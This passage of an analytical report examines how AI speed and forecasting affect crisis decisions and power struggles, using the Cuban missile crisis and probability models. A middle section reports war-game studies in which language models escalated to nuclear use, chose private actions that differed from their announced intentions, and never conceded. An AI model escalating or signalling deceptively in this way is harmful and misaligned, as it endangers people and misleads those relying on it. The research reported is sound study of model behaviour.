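| None | 6 hours | 1.0 | 53% | 50.6% |
| Instant analysis | 5 hours | 1.2 | 59% | 51.8% |
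| All other steps take half as long | 3.5 hours | 1.7 | 69% | 53.8% |
| Both | 2.5 hours | 2.4 | 77% | 55.4% |

Halving the time spent on the slow steps helps A much more than eliminating the analysis. AI can shorten some of these steps, for example by drafting orders, translating messages and sorting incoming reports. But it can't make a minister answer the phone, bring absent members back to the capital or settle an argument between allies.

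Physical movement can take far longer than analysis. In October 1962, the US defense secretary told President John F. Kennedy that the first landing forces could invade Cuba within seven days after an air attack began, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962).

An attacker who locates a mobile missile launcher may still fail to destroy it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that the attacker must then send the location to its forces and carry out the strike, and by that time the launcher may have moved.

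A small gain in speed is worth more when the first to act takes everything. Suppose a party will join whichever of two factions, A or B, makes it a firm offer first. A takes five hours on average and B takes six. If their times vary independently along bell curves with a standard deviation of two hours, A makes the first offer about 64% of the time.

Haste can also lengthen the cycle. If A skips its hour of checking, each decision takes five hours instead of six. But if it then has to redo one decision in four, at five hours each, the average rises to at least 6.25 hours.

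### When delay helps

President Kennedy learned on October 16th, 1962, that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. In *Thirteen Days*, his brother Robert Kennedy (1969) recalled a general feeling at that stage that an air strike could be the only course. The record of the first day supports this recollection, although History News Network's *Was Robert Kennedy Really the Dove* challenges his reputation as a peacemaker. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the morning meeting ended with the Pentagon team due to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion.

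The president and his advisers instead spent five days comparing alternatives and chose a naval quarantine. In later remarks published by the American Presidency Project, the president said they probably would not have chosen as prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours. He added that several members of Congress, who saw the evidence only on the following Monday, had suggested a different course, but he thought they would have agreed with him given the same five days.

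Kennedy had an interest in praising his own decision, and nobody can know what would have followed an early strike. But the extra days exposed weaknesses in the strike plan. According to notes reproduced by Teaching American History, General Maxwell Taylor estimated that an attack would destroy at best 90% of the known missiles, which were probably no more than 60% of the total. By these estimates, the strike would have destroyed at most about 54% of the missiles in Cuba.

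Delay gave the Soviet crews time to prepare more missiles. By October 21st, the CIA estimated that 8 to 12 were operational. The extra time also didn't correct a crucial mistake. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended on October 27th attacking within 36 hours, the CIA still believed that the nuclear warheads had not arrived. Americans learned 30 years later that 162 were already there, according to Time's *Oct. 27, 1962*. The quarantine was safer partly because it didn't depend on the CIA being right about the warheads, and Kennedy could still order a strike later.

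Whether A should wait depends on what it loses by being late. Suppose acting today has a 60% chance of being right, and another day of inquiry would raise this to 75%. If A gains 1 when it is right and loses 1 when it is wrong, acting today is worth 0.2 on average and acting tomorrow is worth 0.5. If A would neither gain nor lose by missing the chance to act, it should wait only if the probability of missing it is below 60%. If missing it would be as bad as acting wrongly, the threshold falls to 20%.

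### Speed and escalation

Nuclear strategists worry that a state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack may adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be a malfunction and reported it as one. Horowitz warns that states might remove people like Petrov from the process, or that such officers might trust a machine too much to question it.

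AI could also speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear they will lose before they have time to think. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that nobody could fully test or foresee how opposing sides' autonomous weapons would interact at high speed, and compares them to trading algorithms that have caused costly surprises.

Horowitz notes that faster detection could give leaders more time to consider their response. The gain can be large when an opponent sets the deadline. Suppose B gives A six hours to answer an ultimatum, and A needs five of them for orders, movement and news. If analysis takes 50 minutes of the remaining hour, A's leaders have ten minutes for discussion. With instant analysis, they would have the full hour, six times as long.

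Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle whether AI makes nuclear crises more or less stable. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident they could retaliate after a first strike. Similarly, a faction that expects to survive a short-term setback can take the time to check a rumor that its leaders are about to be arrested, while one that doesn't may act on the rumor at once.

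### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how AI systems behave under this kind of pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

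Nine games had no stated deadline, and twelve did. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games but escalated sharply when a deadline meant certain defeat. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is full nuclear war, the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways, so Payne can't fully isolate the effect of the deadlines. The sample is also small, and a contrast at least as large as GPT-5.2's would occur about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference.

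The games also show that a forecasting edge can fail in a crisis. Claude made the most accurate forecasts in the open-ended games and won all of them against other models. GPT-5.2 forecast more accurately than Gemini but lost to it in their one open-ended game. In one game with a deadline, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12. It had learned how GPT-5.2 behaved when GPT-5.2 still had time to wait, and it took that earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

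Models also escalated in earlier simulations. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models make decisions for imaginary nations while another model described the consequences. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar results with 12 newer models.

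Models used nuclear weapons much less often in a study with a different design. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording, and put every question to each model five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games.

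Both studies included GPT-5.2, which used such weapons in 64% of Payne's games. Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers, since a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 28% over a 16-turn game. The rest may come from giving the models an opponent to beat.

### What the simulations say about real leaders

Payne's models never made even a minimal concession, whereas the Cuban missile crisis ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his missiles. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. A human leader may also be exhausted, or expect prison after a defeat.

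In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices that groups of students had received in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time.

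The fall in agreement between rounds is partly misleading. The simulation in which models and students agreed most, about a wildfire, had only one round. Its absence from the second round would have lowered agreement there even if the models had behaved the same way throughout. Students are also a poor substitute for presidents. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis.

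These simulations are therefore weak evidence about how leaders behave but more useful for judging an AI adviser. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If A's leader asks such an adviser once and acts immediately, the advice may depend on chance.

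Asking again takes seconds, so A could use some of the time it saves to repeat the question, reword it and have someone argue against the answer. If the answers conflict, A knows not to rely on any one of them, but answers that agree may still share a mistake. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, the most consistent model on escalation questions also chose nuclear use most often.

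## Two worked assessments

An assessor can combine the earlier steps in one calculation. Let $p$ be faction A's success rate and $m$ its effective number of decisions, which is smaller than the actual number when the same error affects several of them. The chance that A wins more decisions than it loses is then roughly

$$\Phi\left((2p-1)\sqrt{m}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a quantity with a bell-curve distribution falls less than $z$ standard deviations above its average. The formula divides A's expected lead by the typical effect of luck, which it takes to be about $\sqrt{m}$ wins.

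Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive nearly the same formula for groups of AI agents that vote on an answer. Their version uses a more exact figure for the effect of luck. At a success rate of 64%, that figure is 4% smaller than the one in the simpler formula, so the simpler formula slightly understates A's chance in the high case. They also warn that a single correlation is only an approximation when some pairs are more alike than others.

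### A five-year struggle

In the first case, A and B compete for control of a government. Every input is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Contested decisions in five years | 200 |
| Share of decisions that A's forecasts change | One quarter |
| A's success rate in those decisions | 54% (low case) or 64% (high case) |
| A's success rate in the others | 50% |
| Correlation between the changed decisions | 0.05 |
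| Risk of ruin | 5% a year |

The version most favorable to A ignores most of these limits and treats all 200 decisions as independent and improved by forecasts. If forecasts change only 50 decisions, and those have a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of independent decisions is 50/(1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 14.5. A's chance of surviving five years is 0.95⁵, or 77%, and multiplying by this gives the last row.

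| Assumptions | No edge | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 decisions independent and improved | 50% | 87% | over 99% |
| 50 decisions changed, correlation 0.05 | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| The same, with a 5% yearly risk of ruin | 39% | 48% | 66% |

With all the limits included, a low-case faction is slightly more likely than not to fail. Its forecasting edge adds 9 percentage points to its chance of surviving and coming out ahead, whereas removing the risk of ruin would add 14.

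A could also come out ahead by just one decision. If A needed to win 60% of the 50 changed decisions to dominate B, its chance would be about 25% in the low case and 48% in the high case, compared with 17% for a faction with no edge.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | No edge | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 48% | 66% |
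| Forecasts change all 200 decisions | 39% | 49% | 68% |
| Forecasts change only 20 decisions | 39% | 47% | 63% |
| No correlation | 39% | 55% | 76% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 39% | 44% | 56% |
| No risk of ruin | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| 16% yearly risk of ruin | 21% | 26% | 36% |

The risk of ruin affects the answer most, followed by the size of the edge and then the correlation. A high-case faction with a 16% yearly risk of ruin does worse than a faction with no edge and a 5% yearly risk.

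Data on dictators suggest that 5% may be too low. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, report that about 5% of monarchs and 16% to 20% of military regime leaders lost power each year between 1946 and 2010. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* gives an average tenure of about 5.4 years for leaders who came to power in coups, and 10.8 years for incumbents after they illegally extended their own rule. If the risk were the same every year, those averages would mean that about 19% and 9% left office each year, respectively.

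Losing office isn't always ruinous, however. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of ousted leaders who had ruled personally faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of those who had led dominant parties. Since a party can survive its leader, an assessor should first decide whether the calculation is about the leader's ruin or the party's.

Multiplying by the chance of survival also assumes that ruin is equally likely whether A is winning or losing. If ruin struck only factions that would have finished behind anyway, the low-case figure would stay at 62%.

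The number of changed decisions seems to matter little, partly because the method is flawed. The formula leaves out the other 150 decisions because neither side has an advantage in them, but luck in those decisions can still wipe out a small lead. If they are included and are independent, A's chance falls from 48% to 46% in the low case and from 66% to 61% in the high case. With only 20 changed decisions, it falls to 42% in the low case and 50% in the high case. Assuming that a quarter of decisions change is also generous, since the adviser in the earlier example changed only 3.5% of A's decisions.

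### A 48-hour crisis

The second case also uses assumed inputs. A and B face 12 decisions in two days, one every four hours. A has the high-case success rate of 64% in each decision, and there is at first no risk of ruin. If the tempo doubles, A makes 24 decisions in the same two days.

| Correlation | 12 decisions | 24 decisions | Unlimited decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 72% | 73% |

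Doubling the tempo helps A considerably if the decisions are independent, but it adds only one percentage point to A's chance if they have a correlation of 0.2. At that correlation, no speed can raise A's chance above 73%, because even an unlimited number of decisions is equivalent to only five independent ones.

The formula counts half of all ties as successes, which matters in a series this short. In an exact calculation for 12 independent decisions, A has a 76% chance of winning more than six and a 14% chance of winning exactly six.

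The ceiling of 73% also depends on how the errors are related. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives the ceiling for a committee whose members all respond partly to one hidden factor. For A's decisions, its formula gives a ceiling of 74% when the hidden factor produces a correlation of 0.2. If the same correlation came instead from a single belief with an 80% chance of being true, like the earlier one about B's leader, the ceiling would be 80%.

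In general, according to *Odds Law* (2026), the limit depends on how often the shared error pushes the success rate below 50%. If the error only reduces A's advantage and never reverses it, A would almost certainly come out ahead over enough decisions. So besides estimating the correlation, an assessor should ask what happens to A when its main belief is false.

A small drop in A's success rate can cancel the gain from deciding faster. Doubling the tempo stops helping if haste lowers that rate from 64% to 60% when decisions are independent, or to about 63% when they have a correlation of 0.2. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) describes one way haste could lower the success rate. In its mathematical model, a group that repeatedly corrects its policy is more likely to overcorrect if it acts again before the last change has had time to work. Nobody has shown that crises follow this model,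 but a faction that sends new orders every two hours may well be reacting to the effects of its own earlier orders.

More decisions can also mean more chances of ruin. Suppose each decision carries a 2% risk of ruin. If the correlation between decisions is 0.2, A's chance of surviving and coming out ahead is 55% with 12 decisions and 44% with 24. Even if the decisions are independent, doubling their number lowers that chance from 65% to 56%. A faster adviser therefore helps most if A uses the time saved to check its decisions, or if the extra decisions are safe.

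The number 12 is hard to justify. Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing ICBe*, recorded 18,783 events in accounts of 471 international crises, or about 40 per crisis for all sides together, including what leaders thought and said. For the Cuban missile crisis, they compiled 51 details that recurred across 2,020 documents. The expert-written account they started from contained only 17 of them. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer the more closely one looks. At a correlation of 0.2 the count hardly affects the answer, but if an assessor assumes independence, counting more finely makes A look stronger.

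A lead after 48 hours may also not last, and Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for seven days.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives every decision equal weight, but decisions in a crisis are seldom equally important. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) find some indication that the early stages are the most volatile, because neither side yet knows the other's limits. Suppose that the first of A's 12 decisions matters as much as the other 11 combined. Whoever wins it almost always finishes ahead, so A's chance is about 64% rather than 83%. Unequal stakes therefore usually make the estimate too high for an actor with an edge, though it would be too low if A forecast the most important decisions especially well.

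The estimate is also too high if rivals adapt well. If B learned to counter A's adviser, so that A's edge shrank steadily to nothing over the five years, A's average success rate would be 52% in the low case and 57% in the high case. Before accounting for the risk of ruin, A's chance of coming out ahead would fall from 62% to 56% in the low case and from 86% to 70% in the high case. If B adapted badly, for example by randomizing decisions in which it had a much better option, the estimate would be too low.

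Gains that make later gains more likely mainly raise the chance of a large lead. Suppose A makes 50 decisions with a starting success rate of 54%, and each win by which it leads or trails B raises or lowers that rate by one point. A's chance of finishing ahead is still about 71%, as it would be if the decisions were independent, because early luck can help B as well. But A's chance of finishing at least 20 wins ahead rises from about 2% to about 16%, and B's rises from almost nothing to about 2%. If A can build on its gains, the method therefore greatly understates the chance of a commanding lead, which is what someone guarding against a seizure of power most needs to know.

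### What an assessor should ask for

Before relying on such an estimate, an assessor should ask for the following evidence.

1. Forecasts that A's adviser and B's analysts made on the same questions before anyone knew the answers. The questions should resemble the decisions in the contest, with similar horizons.
2. A count of the upcoming decisions that the forecasts change, made in the way described earlier and weighted by their stakes.
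3. A's success rate in separate batches of past decisions, and a list of the beliefs on which many of its decisions rely. Correlations between advisers who answer the same question are not a substitute. Bertalanič and Fortuna's estimates of 0.56 to 0.85 for debating AI agents, for example, don't show how closely A's wins and losses move together across different decisions.
4. If A consults several models, their answers to the same questions with known outcomes. Li and Hai analyzed 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. On the hidden scores in their model, errors from repeated runs of one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and those from different families of open models averaged about 0.6. Asking one model three times and taking the majority answer barely reduced its errors.
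5. The fates of comparable actors, including those who lost early. The records should distinguish defeats that ended a career from those that ended a whole faction.
6. The time each side actually took to observe, decide and act in earlier crises, and how often it had to redo rushed decisions.
7. Which of A's gains rivals can reverse, by what means and how soon. The assessor should also find out whether B can buy the same adviser.

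The assessor should give a range for every input and also report the result for an actor with no edge. Without the 39% in the first case, for example, a reader might take 48% as evidence that forecasting had harmed A.

Several signs suggest that an estimate is wrong.

- A small edge produces near-certainty. With 14.5 effective decisions and no risk of ruin, A would need a success rate of about 72% to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. A higher figure for a smaller edge probably means that someone has assumed independence.
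- Dividing one decision into three noticeably raises A's chance. The three parts probably depend on the same judgment, so the assumed correlation is too low.
- A's success rate varies much more from one batch of decisions to the next than the assumed correlation allows.
- A wins mostly minor decisions and loses the important ones, so its success rate overstates its gains.
- A wins far less often than the assessor expected. If the true rate were 64%, A would win 54 or fewer of 100 independent decisions only about 2% of the time. With a correlation of 0.05, it would do so about 21% of the time, so one bad run would be weak evidence.
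- The estimate relies on advisers agreeing with one another. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their hidden scores, it happened about once in 67.
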